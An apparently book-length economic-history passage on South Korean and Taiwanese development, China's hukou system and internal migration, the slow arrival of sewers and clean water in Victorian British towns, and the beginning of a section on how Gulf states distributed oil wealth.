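Workers had little say in the bargain between the government and business. In late 1970 Chun Tae-il, a 22-year-old garment worker, burned himself to death to protest conditions in Seoul's clothing workshops. From late 1971 South Korean unions needed official approval to bargain or strike. In May 1980 soldiers killed well over a hundred civilians while crushing an uprising in Gwangju. Mass protests in June 1987 forced the government to accept direct presidential elections, and workers held more than 3,000 strikes that summer.

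In Taiwan, Kuomintang troops killed thousands of people after an uprising in 1947. Strikes were illegal under martial law, which lasted until 1987, and voters did not directly elect a president until 1996. Geddes's comparison of developing countries gives little reason to think that this repression was necessary for growth.

Many of the South Koreans who worked through the boom became poor in old age. According to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, about 40 percent of South Koreans over 65 had less than half the median income in 2020, compared with an average of 14 percent across its members. The country started a national pension only in 1988 and extended it to the whole working population in 1999, too late for many people to build up much of a pension. Many had also spent their savings on their children's education and expected those children to support them.

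Birth rates in South Korea and Taiwan have fallen further than almost anywhere else. Official statistics put South Korea's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates, at 0.72 in 2023, and it has recovered only slightly since. Taiwan's was about 0.87 that year. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration.

### Compressed modernity

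The South Korean sociologist Chang Kyung-sup connects these problems through his theory of "compressed modernity", a condition in which economic, political and cultural changes happen so quickly that old and new ways of life exist side by side. A Korean woman might work in an office while her husband's parents expect her to look after them as a farmer's wife would have done in 1950. Chang argues that the state kept welfare spending low by relying on families to educate children and care for the sick and old. Families became overloaded, and younger people reacted by avoiding marriage and children.

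Old-age poverty fits the theory well. In a 1998 government survey, about nine in ten South Koreans said that families should support elderly parents. By 2018 only about a quarter said so, although the later survey also offered the option that families and the state should share the responsibility. The expectation weakened before the pension system could replace family support.

The evidence on births is more mixed. Japan industrialised earlier than South Korea and Taiwan and had a higher fertility rate in 2023, at 1.2, as Chang's theory would predict. But Chile's rate has fallen close to 1 without growth on the Korean scale. The timing of South Korea's decline also fits the theory poorly. Its fertility rate fell below replacement level in the early 1980s, while the government was campaigning for smaller families, and dropped from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, long after the fastest growth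 had ended. Chang can reply that people deciding whether to have children now grew up in the overloaded families he describes. But housing costs, long working hours and expensive private tutoring could produce the same fall, and national birth rates alone are not enough to distinguish their effects from those of the speed of the earlier change.

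## How China moved hundreds of millions of people to its cities

Like South Korea's government, China's relied on families to look after children and old people, but its laws often kept the worker in one province and the rest of the family in another. About 172 million Chinese people, 18 percent of the population, lived in towns and cities in 1978. By the end of 2025 the figure was 954 million, or 67.9 percent, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The increase is more than twice the population of the United States. Some of the additional urban residents never moved, because they were born in a town or because a town spread over their village.

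### What the hukou ties to a place

Every Chinese citizen has a hukou, a household registration that records where the person officially belongs. China's legislature set up the national system in 1958. Officials classed each household as agricultural or non-agricultural, and until 1998 children inherited their mother's status. A city hukou brought grain rations and usually a state job with housing, health care and a pension, while a rural one brought a share of the village's land. Farmers could not easily buy food in a city without ration coupons, so few stayed long.

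Rationing ended in the early 1990s, but other benefits still depended on the hukou:

- Schools: cities gave places first to children with a local hukou, and pupils normally had to sit the university entrance exam in their home province.
- Health care: rural insurance paid most of the bill only near home.
- Pensions: the basic scheme that covers most rural people paid about 220 yuan a month on average in 2023 (roughly $30). Retired urban employees received more than 3,000.
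- Housing: cities kept most subsidised rental flats for registered residents.

Liu Yulin, a migrant worker in the city of Nanchang, told People's Daily for *From Moving In to Fitting In* (2026) that when she was pregnant in 2021, some prenatal tests would have cost her about 2,000 yuan there. Instead, she took two days off for each check-up and rode a coach for more than three hours to her home town, where the tests were subsidised. When she was pregnant again in 2025, Nanchang gave her the same discounts as local women.

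### Free to move, but not to settle

The migration began with a change in farming. In late 1978 eighteen families in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided the collective's land among themselves, agreeing that each family would deliver a quota to the state and keep the rest. Provincial leaders tolerated such deals, and by the end of 1983 nearly all villages farmed this way. The economist Justin Yifu Lin estimated in 1992 that the switch to household farming accounted for almost half the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984. Families who kept their surplus worked harder, and many needed fewer workers in the fields.

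Rural factories took on many of the spare workers. Township and village enterprises employed 28 million people in 1978 and 135 million in 1996. The category came to include private and family firms as well as those that local governments ran. Officials encouraged farmers to "leave the land but not the village". In 1980 the government opened four special economic zones on the south coast, with low taxes for foreign investors. As export factories multiplied there in the 1990s, they drew workers from the poorer inland provinces.

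The government loosened the rules on movement in stages. From 1984 farmers could move to small towns if they supplied their own grain, and from 1985 they could live in cities on temporary permits. The police could still detain people without the right papers and send them home. In 2003 Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old graphic designer, died after being beaten in custody in Guangzhou, and public anger led the government to abolish that power. But a temporary permit did not bring a local hukou, so a worker could live in a city for twenty years and still legally be a temporary resident.

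China officially counts migrants in several ways. The best-known count is of migrant workers, who numbered 301 million in 2025. It includes anyone with a rural hukou who worked outside farming, or away from home, for at least six months. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' annual survey (2026), 121 million of them worked in their home township. The other 180 million had left it, including 68 million who had crossed a provincial border.

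A wider count includes children, students and other people who do not work. The bureau's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) puts the "floating population", people living outside the city area where they have their hukou, at 358 million, about a quarter of China's population.

### What migration added to growth

Moving workers off farms raised output in China, as it had in the Soviet Union. To measure the effect, the economists Trevor Tombe and Xiaodong Zhu (2019) first worked out how costly it was to move. They inferred this from how few people went. If a city pays three times as much as a village and hardly anyone leaves, something must be holding people back:

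moving cost = (real income there / real income at home) × (stayers / movers)^(1/κ)

Here κ measures how strongly workers respond to income gaps. If κ is 1.5 and the number of stayers per mover halves while incomes stay the same, the cost of moving has fallen by 37 percent.

Tombe and Zhu combined these costs with similar estimates for trade. They found that falling trade and migration costs together accounted for 36 percent of China's growth in output per worker between 2000 and 2005. Changes within China contributed more than lower foreign trade costs, and migration accounted for only part of the 36 percent. The migration cost includes everything that kept people at home, from hukou rules to homesickness. In a 2020 study with Tongtong Hao and Ruiqi Sun, they estimated that this cost fell by 45 percent between 2000 and 2015, and that the fall explained most of the shift of workers out of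 farming.

These results depend on an economic model. Simply comparing places that relaxed their hukou rules with places that did not would be misleading, because cities did not choose their rules at random. The economist Yuan Tian found that places which gained more export business after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 adopted friendlier rules for migrants, so some of the differences between the two groups would come from the export boom rather than the hukou reforms.

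Cynthia Kinnan, Shing-Yi Wang and Yongxiang Wang (2018) studied how access to migration affected rural households. In the 1960s and 1970s the government had sent millions of urban teenagers to live in villages, which created lasting ties between particular provinces. When a province later relaxed its hukou rules, villagers with old ties to it gained a better chance to migrate than villagers elsewhere. Their households' spending became steadier from year to year. They also held fewer assets, probably because they needed less protection against a bad harvest.

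Qingen Gai, Naijia Guo, Bingjing Li, Qinghua Shi and Xiaodong Zhu (2021) studied a rural pension that the government introduced county by county from 2009. They found that it made migration easier for households with elderly members, and used this to separate the effect of moving on earnings from differences between the people who moved and those who stayed. More than half of the earnings gap between farm and city work was a real difference in productivity, and the rest arose because more able workers tended to leave. They calculated that giving every region the hukou rules of the most liberal one would raise China's productivity by 1.1 percent. This gain is small compared with the earlier ones, possibly because the largest barriers had already fallen.

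There is also evidence that cheap migrant labour slowed firms' technical progress. Clément Imbert and colleagues (2022) followed manufacturing firms from 2001 to 2006, using falls in crop prices to predict when farmers would leave for the cities. Firms in cities that received more migrants came to rely more on labour and, in the longer run, innovated less.

### Left-behind children and rural schools

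Many migrants left their children with grandparents because city schools would not take them or charged high fees. Counts of these children vary widely. The All-China Women's Federation, an official body, put the number in the countryside at 61 million in 2010. In 2016 the Ministry of Civil Affairs counted 9 million. Most of the drop came from the ministry's narrower definition, which left out children who still had one parent at home able to look after them. UNICEF and Chinese statisticians, using the 2020 census and a broader definition, counted 42 million in rural areas.

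The effects of separation are harder to measure than the number of children affected, because parents who migrate differ from those who stay. Hongliang Zhang and colleagues (2014) compared the same primary school pupils' results before and after their parents left a county in Hunan province. When both parents were away, a child's scores fell by about 5 percentile points in both maths and Chinese. When only one parent left, there was no clear effect. The study was careful, but it covered only one county and did not look at loneliness or later health.

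The children also attended weaker schools. In *Invisible China* (2020), Scott Rozelle and Natalie Hell argue that low rural schooling is the biggest threat to China's growth. They report that only about 30 percent of Chinese workers had attended high school, a lower share than in any other middle-income country. Their research teams found widespread anaemia, intestinal worms and uncorrected short sight among rural pupils. These problems can be cheap to fix. In a randomised trial Rozelle helped run, free glasses raised short-sighted pupils' maths scores by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

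Poor schooling is one of the better-measured problems, because censuses record everyone's education. The 2025 population survey found 515 million people with at least a senior secondary education, or about 43 percent of those aged 15 or over. This is an improvement on the figure in Rozelle and Hell's book, although the age groups differ. Migrant workers lag behind, and 65 percent of them have no more than a junior secondary education.

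### Pay, injuries and air

Migrants who had left their home township earned an average of 5,774 yuan a month in 2025. The statistics bureau's wage figures work out to about 10,800 yuan a month at state-owned, foreign and other larger urban employers, and about 6,000 at private firms. Migrants therefore earned roughly what private firms paid and a little over half of what the larger employers paid. The comparison is rough because the two surveys cover different groups, and the bureau averages migrants' pay only over the months they worked. Schooling and experience explain part of the gap.

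Many migrants will also have small pensions. Caixin's *China's Rural Migrant Workers Age as Shift to Services Weighs on Pay* (2026) reports that migrants' average age was 43.3 in 2025 and that a record 32 percent were over 50. Those who never joined an urban employee pension scheme could end up like the South Koreans who worked through their country's boom and became poor in old age.

Workplace injuries and disease are the most poorly measured harms. Official statistics record 18,261 deaths in workplace accidents in 2025 but do not separate migrants from other workers. Occupational disease is even harder to count. By the end of 2021 the health authorities had recorded 915,000 cases of pneumoconiosis, a lung disease caused by dust, and believed about 450,000 of these patients were alive. Love Save Pneumoconiosis, a Chinese charity, estimates that about 6 million migrant workers have the disease.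 Workers usually needed an employer's records to get a diagnosis, and many construction workers and miners had no written contract.

Air pollution is now measured fairly well, but for years the data were unreliable for the same reason as the Soviet harvest reports. Cities reported their own readings, and officials' careers partly depended on them. When the central government installed automatic monitors, reported levels of PM10, a standard measure of dust and soot, jumped by about 35 percent.

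The best evidence on the harm from coal smoke comes from a heating policy that began in the 1950s, when the state supplied cheap coal for winter heating only to cities north of the Huai River. Avraham Ebenstein and colleagues (2017) compared places just north and south of the river. Particulate pollution (PM10) was 46 percent higher on the northern side, and people there lived about 3.1 years less. The hukou made it harder for them to move away. The comparison measures the harm from coal smoke, but not how much of China's smoke came from urban growth. The air has improved greatly since 2013. In 2025, 73 percent of the 339 government-monitored cities met the national standard, though that standard allowed seven times as much fine dust as the World Health Organization recommends.

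### Why few large slums grew

China's cities grew without vast shanty towns like those on the edges of Mumbai or Lagos. Factories and building firms housed many of their workers in dormitories. Bonet (2026), in *'Hukou,' the invisible border that follows China's internal migrants*, reports from one surviving example, the housing complex for workers at Foxconn's plant in Zhengzhou. Other migrants rented rooms in "urban villages", where farmers built cheap apartment blocks after the city surrounded their land. These housed roughly half of Shenzhen's population. The buildings were crowded and often dark, but most had piped water and electricity. The United Nations, whose definition of a slum includes overcrowding, counted about a quarter of China's urban residents as living in slums in 2014.

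The hukou also kept down the number of people who needed housing in the cities. Workers who expected to go home left their children and parents in the village, so the city did not have to build schools or clinics for them. Officials estimated that about 20 million migrants were out of work in early 2009, during the global financial crisis. Because each family had kept its land, most of them could return to a house and a plot, and no large unrest followed.

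Political control mattered too, since the state banned independent unions and the police could clear settlements. In November 2017, a fire in a building full of migrants in Beijing killed 19 people. The city then began a safety campaign that drove tens of thousands of migrants out of their homes within weeks, in freezing weather. Protests were still common. The police counted 87,000 "public order disturbances" in 2005, after which the government stopped publishing the figure.

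This stability was hard on migrants. They lived apart from their families, put up with bad housing, and could not sell their village house or land to outsiders to raise money for a home in the city. Rachel Ngai, Christopher Pissarides and Jin Wang (2019) found that restrictions on trading land did more to keep people in farming than the denial of city services did.

The fear of losing land still keeps many migrants from taking a city hukou. Since 2020, Nanchang has offered one to anybody who asks, but Liu Yulin and her husband declined because they worried they might lose their farmland when the current contract ended. In a survey of migrant workers published by the statistics bureau, 48 percent did not want to move their hukou to a town, and only 12.5 percent had done so. Almost 97 percent wanted to keep their village plot.

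### Trying policies in a few places first

The government often let a few places try a change before applying it everywhere. Household farming spread from poor counties in Anhui and Sichuan, and foreign investment began in four small zones. A failed trial would have hurt one county or city, whereas the communes of the Great Leap Forward had reached almost every village within months. Trials also helped persuade sceptics in the leadership, who could see the harvests.

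Policy trials can still give misleading results. Shaoda Wang and David Yang, who collected data on China's policy experiments since 1980, found that more than 80 percent took place in richer-than-average areas. Local officials hoping for promotion also put extra money and effort into the experiments. The central government did not fully account for either factor, so it tended to overestimate how well the policies would work nationally.

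Hukou reform is also difficult for a city to carry out alone, because the city then attracts people from all the places that have kept their restrictions. Zhengzhou relaxed its settlement rules in 2003 and reversed course a year later, after newcomers had overcrowded its schools. The trial made open settlement look more expensive than it would have been if many cities had relaxed their rules together.

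### The rules in 2026

In 2014 the central government ended the distinction between agricultural and non-agricultural hukou and began to set settlement rules by city size. In a five-year plan of July 2024, it told cities with fewer than 3 million urban residents to drop their limits on settlement and encouraged the largest cities to abolish annual quotas. By December 2025 the smaller cities had largely complied and those of 3 to 5 million had eased their conditions, according to China Daily's *China advances urban-rural integration* (2025). The largest cities still used points systems, which score applicants on things like years of work and residence.

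Because a hukou in the most popular cities is still hard to get, the government has begun to separate benefits from it. In May 2026 the State Council (2026), China's cabinet, instructed local governments to provide basic services where people live. Cities must let anyone who works there join the employee insurance schemes, and must subsidise health insurance equally for people with a residence permit. They should also find state-funded school places for migrant children and open public rental housing to more settled workers. Where places are short, a city may still ration them by points for a time, based mainly on years of work and residence, but it may no longer demand a degree or a record of high tax payments.

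Much of this was already under way. *Home Is Where the Heart Is at Peace* (Peng, 2026) reports that over 250 million people live in towns without a local hukou, and that about three-quarters of basic services were open to those with a residence permit. Sichuan province already provided 64 of 84 services by place of residence and aims to have the new system basically in place by 2030, according to *Sichuan Provides Basic Public Services by Place of Residence* (Zhang Shoushuai, 2026). Local trials continue. In October 2026, Foshan dropped its points system for hukou, and nine cities in the Pearl River Delta began to recognise one another's qualifying years, according to *Household Registration Reform in the Pearl River Delta* (Lai, 2026).

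The State Council left the largest cities to set their own pace. Beijing's points system admits 6,000 people a year, and in 2026 it took 6,003 because of tied scores (Chen 2026, *Beijing's 2026 Points-Based Settlement List*). About 8 million residents of Beijing lack a local hukou, though some can get one by other routes, such as certain government jobs. Access to the university entrance exam is the hardest benefit to obtain without a local hukou. *Will reluctance from local government undermine reforms to China's hukou system?* (Phoebe Zhang 2026) describes Wang Ming and his wife, who have lived in Beijing for more than twenty years and work for a bank and an insurance company. Their 12-year-old son will have to sit the exam in Liaoning, the province where the family has its hukou.

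The cities are reluctant partly because local governments pay for most schools and clinics. The State Council has promised to tie more central funding and building land to the number of people who actually live in a place. Registered residents may also resist. *Who Deserves Welfare?* (Social Policy Blog, 2026) summarises a survey experiment in which Shanghai locals judging who deserved welfare gave more weight to a Shanghai hukou than to whether the person worked, lived or owned a home in the city.

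## Why British cities got clean water and sewers so late

Chinese cities could copy pipes, pumps and treatment works that other countries had used for a century, and the hukou limited how many families they had to serve. British cities in the early nineteenth century had neither advantage. Britain was the first country to industrialise, so no council could visit an older factory city to see how it disposed of its sewage.

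About a quarter of the English lived in towns in 1800. By 1851, more than half the people of England and Wales did, according to Davenport's *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (2020). The wool town of Bradford grew from about 13,000 people in 1801 to 104,000 in 1851.

### How deadly the towns were

Davenport estimates that a baby born in Manchester between 1838 and 1844 could expect to live 28 years, and one born in Liverpool 27. William Farr, the statistician at the government office that registered births and deaths, calculated 45 years for Surrey, which was still mostly rural, and 41 for England and Wales.

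Deaths among young children accounted for much of the gap. In Liverpool, 24 percent of babies died before their first birthday, and 30 percent of those who reached it died before their fifth, so 53 percent survived to five (0.76 × 0.70). The same calculation gives 83 percent for a group of mostly rural districts in Devon.

Historians disagree about whether the towns were becoming deadlier. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued in 1998 that life expectancy in the largest towns fell to 29 or 30 in the 1830s and 1840s, and blamed neglect by town governments. Davenport replies that their figure for the 1830s came from Glasgow alone, and that their Manchester figure left out healthier outlying areas that later figures included. She estimates that average life expectancy in seven big towns was 33 in both 1838–44 and the 1860s. Deaths among children aged one to four did rise in the 1830s, but they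 also rose in English villages, and later in Stockholm, which was hardly growing. She thinks a more dangerous strain of scarlet fever was an important cause. Szreter and Mooney disputed her argument, and she answered them in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*.

Some of the fall in deaths after 1870 would have happened without new water pipes or sewers, because part of it came from the decline of scarlet fever. The disease caused 13 to 15 percent of deaths at ages one to four between 1851 and 1880, but only 2 percent in the 1890s.

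### From Chadwick's report to the compulsory Act

Edwin Chadwick, a civil servant who had helped design the harsh Poor Law of 1834, became interested in sanitation because poor relief still cost more than he had expected. He concluded that disease was making workers destitute. His *Report on the Sanitary Condition of the Labouring Population* (1842) put the average age at death in labourers' families at 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. These averages exaggerate the difference, because a town with many young families will have more child deaths even if it is equally healthy. Chadwick wanted piped water in every home and sewers to carry the waste out of town.

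The Public Health Act of 1848 was mostly permissive. If a tenth of its ratepayers asked, a town could set up a local board of health with power to build sewers. A central board could impose a local one only where more than 23 people in every 1,000 died each year, and even then the local board largely decided how much to build. Chadwick's opponents drove him out of government in 1854. Parliament passed stronger Acts in 1866 and 1872, and the Public Health Act of 1875 consolidated towns' duties to provide for sewage and clean water.

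Thirty-three years passed between Chadwick's report and the 1875 Act, which was longer than the average life in Liverpool. Heavy spending began only in the 1870s. Britain's death rate fell from 22 per 1,000 in 1851 to 18 in 1900 (Chapman 2018, *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861-1900*). Life expectancy in Davenport's seven towns rose from 33 in the 1860s to 39 in the 1890s. Infant deaths did not begin their lasting fall until after 1900.

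### What held the towns back

Most doctors and officials believed that disease came from miasma, the foul air that rotting matter gives off. The theory was wrong, but acting on it could still help, because clearing away filth also removes germs. The miasma theory therefore explains some bad designs better than it explains the delay. In the late 1840s, officials who feared smells more than dirty water had London's cesspools flushed into the Thames, from which several companies drew drinking water. Cholera then killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1849. John Snow, a London doctor, argued that year that the disease spread through water, but few officials accepted this until the 1860s.

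Engineers also had to learn by trial and error. Croydon, south of London, completed one of the first systems of narrow pipe sewers in the early 1850s. Pipes blocked and broke, and an outbreak of fever followed. Cautious ratepayers elsewhere could reasonably question whether the new sewers worked.

Ratepayers had a stronger motive for delay because towns paid for the work through the rates, a tax on property. A shopkeeper who owned six cottages might pay the rates on all of them, while most of the benefit went to his tenants' children. He could try to recover the cost through the rent, but his tenants had little to spare. Szreter explains in *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain* that property owners who could afford it moved their own families to the suburbs. Towns also had little reason to clean their sewage before tipping it into a river, because the people who would have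 benefited lived downstream.

Robert Allen calculates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He calls this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. On Allen's account, new machinery made capital scarce and profits high, and wages caught up after 1840 once factory owners had reinvested enough of those profits. Gregory Clark's wage series, by contrast, shows workers gaining substantially from the 1820s. Nicholas Crafts (2022) accepts that wages lagged when he measures them by what workers could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income barely changed. Food and rent became expensive relative to the things workers made, so a wage that kept pace with the value of their output bought less. Crafts therefore blames slow productivity growth more than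 a shift of income towards factory owners. Whichever explanation is right, few labouring families could pay for a better house or a private water supply.

Weak town government was one reason for the delay. Manchester and Birmingham had no elected councils until 1838. Many towns could not legally borrow enough for large works, so they left water to private companies, which had little reason to lay pipes in streets where people could not pay. In 1870 companies still supplied nine of the 16 largest English towns outside London, as Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022) show in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*.

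Councils that could borrow still had to pay interest. Chapman's *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* finds that, among more than 800 town councils, those facing higher interest rates invested less in sanitation. Cheaper borrowing after 1887 led councils to invest more in water and sewers, which reduced infant deaths.

### Szreter's argument about votes and loans

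Szreter argues in *Health and Wealth* that a partial extension of the vote made the problem worse. Small groups of wealthy men ran most chartered towns until the Municipal Reform Act of 1835 gave the vote to ratepayers. Control then passed to what he calls a "shopocracy" of shopkeepers and small landlords, who for a generation elected councillors who promised to keep the rates low.

Reforms in 1869 gave the municipal vote to many more working-class tenants, including those whose landlords paid their rates. Politicians could now win by promising improvements that small property owners opposed. Joseph Chamberlain, a rich screw manufacturer, did this in Birmingham, where he became mayor in 1873. His Liberal organisation canvassed ward by ward, and nonconformist ministers preached that improving the city was a religious duty. Large employers supported the spending because they wanted healthier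 workers.

Chamberlain's council in Birmingham borrowed heavily to buy the city's gas and water companies, and used the gas profits to pay for other improvements. Glasgow competed with Birmingham, and smaller towns followed. National laws gave councils access to cheap long-term loans, so they could spread the cost of a sewer over decades of use. In 1905 local government briefly spent more than central government.

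Szreter's account fits the timing well, since spending took off soon after the vote widened. Disease theory cannot explain the change, because the remedy that towns adopted in the 1870s was largely the one Chadwick had proposed in 1842. But by then towns had also grown richer during two decades of prosperity, the law had become stricter and loans had become cheaper. Birmingham's story alone cannot show how much of the new spending was due to the new voters.

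### Did the spending save lives?

Chapman tested whether the pipes and sewers reduced deaths by matching the accounts of about 900 town authorities to deaths in about 630 registration districts between 1861 and 1900. He measured investment by each town's outstanding debt per head, because towns borrowed for nearly all large works. Hull, for example, had about twice as much investment per head as Sunderland in the 1890s. Life expectancy in the two towns had been similar in the 1860s, but by the 1890s it was three years higher in Hull.

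Towns with more deaths also invested more, so a simple comparison makes sewers appear to increase deaths. Chapman therefore compared each district with itself over time and removed changes that affected every district in the same decade. With this method, investment explains about 30 percent of the fall in deaths.

The true effect could be larger if towns built sewers when they expected deaths to rise. To allow for this, Chapman used each town's debt in the previous decade to predict its current debt, and estimated the effect of the predicted part. This raised the share to between 45 and 60 percent. The method assumes that earlier debt affects later deaths only through later infrastructure, which is doubtful, and Chapman warns against relying on the exact figure. He found that investment had no detectable effect on deaths from childbirth or violence, which sewers should not change, or on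 deaths from waterborne disease in the rural parts of the same districts. These checks make it less likely that he was measuring a general improvement in health.

Debt is a crude measure of sanitation, since it includes loans for trams and gasworks and falls when a town repays a loan, even though the sewer is still there. Aidt and colleagues instead added up what each town spent:

sewers this year = sewers last year + new spending − wear

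They assumed no wear in their main calculation, because towns paid for repairs out of a separate budget. They also counted deaths within each town's exact boundaries rather than in registration districts, which often included farmland. That choice limited them to the 16 largest towns outside London, and to 11 for the main test, which covers 1880 to 1909.

Sewers explained about 13 percent of the fall in deaths in those 11 towns. Water investment had no clear effect by itself, though sewers reduced deaths only where towns had already invested enough in water, which makes sense because flush toilets need a water supply. Oddly, the study detected no effect of sewers on deaths from diarrhoea or typhoid, the diseases that sewers should prevent most directly.

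Earlier water schemes may have achieved more. Aidt and colleagues traced water loans back to the 1840s for Liverpool, Manchester, Salford and Leeds. Water investment explained 39 percent of the fall in infant deaths there between 1845 and 1884, but had little effect on adult deaths. The effect was at most a third as large when they included later decades. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only four towns and the result is borderline by the strictest statistical test they used.

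They also tried to reproduce Chapman's result in their 16 towns. For 1871 to 1900, debt explained about 11 percent of the fall in deaths, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. When they added the 1860s, the share rose to 35 percent. Early investment could have saved the most lives, or the rise could be a measurement error. The government did not publish towns' debts until 1867, so the figures for the 1860s cover only the end of the decade.

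Hinde and Harris are more sceptical. Their *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales, 1851-1910* follows 588 areas, and in related work they found no obvious connection between towns' loans and the timing of their health gains. Deaths also fell in the countryside, where nobody was building large sewers. Better food, milder scarlet fever and less tuberculosis could all have lowered deaths in both town and country.

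### The American dispute

The effect of clean water on deaths is easier to measure in American cities, because a city could start filtering its water in a single year and change what most residents drank. In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller compared 13 cities that adopted filtration and chlorination at different times between 1900 and 1936. They concluded that clean water explained 43 percent of the fall in total deaths and a larger share of the fall in infant deaths.

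In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) studied public health measures in 25 cities from 1900 to 1940, including sewage treatment and bacterial standards for milk. They found that filtration reduced infant deaths by 11 to 12 percent, but found no such benefit from the other measures. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that 79 of the 410 infant death counts in the 2005 study were copied incorrectly, and that correcting them cut the study's estimated effect on infant deaths by two-thirds.

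Cutler and Miller (2022) acknowledged the data errors and agreed that the effect on infants was smaller, but they still attribute 38 percent of the fall in total deaths to filtration. The correction seriously weakens the claim about infants, while the two teams still disagree widely about total deaths.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Places and years | Measure of sanitation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
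| Chapman | about 630 districts in England and Wales, 1861–1900 | town debt | 30% of the fall in deaths, or 45–60% using earlier debt |
| Aidt and colleagues | 11 English towns, 1880–1909 | spending on sewers | 13% of the fall in deaths |
| Aidt and colleagues | 4 English towns, 1845–84 | water loans | 39% of the fall in infant deaths |
| Cutler and Miller | 13 American cities, 1900–36 | dates of filtration | 38% of the fall in deaths, after corrections |
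| Anderson, Charles and Rees | 25 American cities, 1900–40 | dates of four measures | filtration cut infant deaths by 11–12% |

Anderson and his co-authors report the percentage by which filtration lowered infant deaths, whereas the other percentages are shares of a decline. Infant deaths in American cities fell by roughly three-quarters between 1900 and 1940, so a 12 percent cut would explain about a sixth of the fall.

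A study that begins in 1880 also includes a lot of spending that could not have reduced deaths much. A town's first supply of fairly clean water probably saved more lives than its second reservoir. After 1875, Birmingham, Leicester, Nottingham and Sheffield spent large sums on buying existing waterworks, which did not necessarily improve the water. Birmingham later built a long aqueduct from Wales, mainly to supply a growing population that already had good water.

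Diseases also spread in different ways. In one survey of historical outbreaks, contaminated water was the source of 83 percent of classic cholera outbreaks and 74 percent of typhoid outbreaks, but less than 2 percent of ordinary salmonella outbreaks. Many of the infections that killed babies spread through food, flies and unwashed hands, so clean water could end cholera while infants went on dying of diarrhoea, as they did in large numbers during the hot summers of the 1890s.

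These differences make it hard to settle on one percentage. Investment in water and sewers very probably saved many lives in British towns, but the best-measured figure, 13 percent for sewers after 1880, is much lower than Chapman's highest estimates. It also leaves out the gains from earlier water schemes.

### Ignorance or politics?

Victorian leaders knew that the towns were deadly, and they had Chadwick's plan for water and sewers. The government began registering deaths in 1837, and its statisticians published death rates that reformers used to shame the worst places. Szreter stresses that the urban middle and upper classes understood the danger even between cholera epidemics.

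Some councils took over their town's water supply without waiting for germ theory or a wider electorate. Liverpool did so in 1848, Salford in 1850, Manchester in 1851 and Leeds in 1852. Manchester also built reservoirs in the Pennines and sold some of the water to Salford. Small ratepayers dominated the electorate in all four towns at the time, which is evidence against the claim that voting reform was necessary.

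The historian J. A. Hassan attributes the early water schemes to industrial demand. Textile and other manufacturers needed large amounts of clean, soft water, and he thinks the schemes did little for public health. If he is right, the early towns support a broader version of Szreter's argument, in which councils acted when people with political influence expected to gain. Employers wanted water for their factories in the 1850s, but tenants, who had the most to gain from sewers, could not yet vote in large numbers.

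The early schemes had mixed results. In Davenport's figures, infant deaths per 1,000 births fell from 235 to 200 in Manchester between 1838–44 and the 1860s, and from 206 to 174 in Salford. They hardly changed in Liverpool, at 236 and 234, and rose from 184 to 195 in Leeds. Irish families fleeing famine had crowded into Liverpool in the late 1840s, and poor birth records distort the earliest figures. Even so, a councillor in 1865 could not have shown that the schemes had clearly worked in all four places.

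Politics and money explain most of the delay between 1842 and the 1870s, because knowledge of the basic remedy changed little in that time. Ignorance did more harm once towns began to spend. Many councils built sewers that emptied raw sewage into rivers, and clear guidance on treating it came only after 1898.

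## How the Gulf states distributed sudden oil wealth

Foreign oil companies paid Gulf rulers directly, so the rulers could build waterworks, schools and hospitals without taxing their subjects. They faced no equivalent of the British ratepayers who had delayed sewers to avoid paying for them. Until the early 1950s, boats brought much of Kuwait's drinking water from the Shatt al-Arab, a river at the head of the Gulf. In 1953 the government opened a plant that distilled seawater.

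Before oil, Kuwait, Qatar and the seven emirates that formed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 1971 lived mainly on pearls, fishing and trade. Cheap cultured pearls from Japan ruined the pearl trade around 1930. Saudi Arabia, which is far larger, lived on herding, dates and income from pilgrims to Mecca. The table gives rounded United Nations estimates, which are rough for the earliest years.

| Country | First oil exports | Population, 1950 and 1985 | Life expectancy, 1960 and 1985 |
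|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1946 | 150,000 and 1.7 million | about 60 and over 70 |
| Qatar | 1949 | 25,000 and 370,000 | about 60 and over 70 |
| UAE | 1962 | 70,000 and 1.4 million | about 50 and 70 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1939 | 3 million and 13 million | about 45 and 66 |

About 15 percent of Saudi men and 2 percent of Saudi women could read in 1970, compared with 73 and 48 percent in 1990. Riyadh grew from roughly 100,000 people in 1950 to over a million in 1980. The share of Saudi Arabia's people living in towns rose by about 15 percentage points a decade between 1950 and 1980, slightly faster than in South Korea.

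Income figures are hard to interpret. By Angus Maddison's older estimates, Kuwait's GDP per head in 1950 was three times that of the United States, because a foreign company was pumping a great deal of oil in a country with very few people. Saudi GDP per head rose about sixfold between 1950 and 1980, then fell by about a third in the next decade as oil prices dropped and the population grew.

Oil was not the only reason people in the Gulf lived longer. In Tunisia, which had little oil, life expectancy rose from the low forties to the mid-sixties over the same 25 years, partly because vaccines and antibiotics had become cheap everywhere. The Gulf's schools, roads and cities are harder to explain without oil money.

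### How the money reached citizens

Kuwait first distributed its oil wealth through land. From the early 1950s the government bought houses and plots in the old town, often for far more than they were worth, and sold families cheap plots in new suburbs. A household that owned a mud-brick house near the harbour could become rich by selling it to the government. Merchants and members of the ruling family gained most, because they had the money to buy land ahead of planned development.

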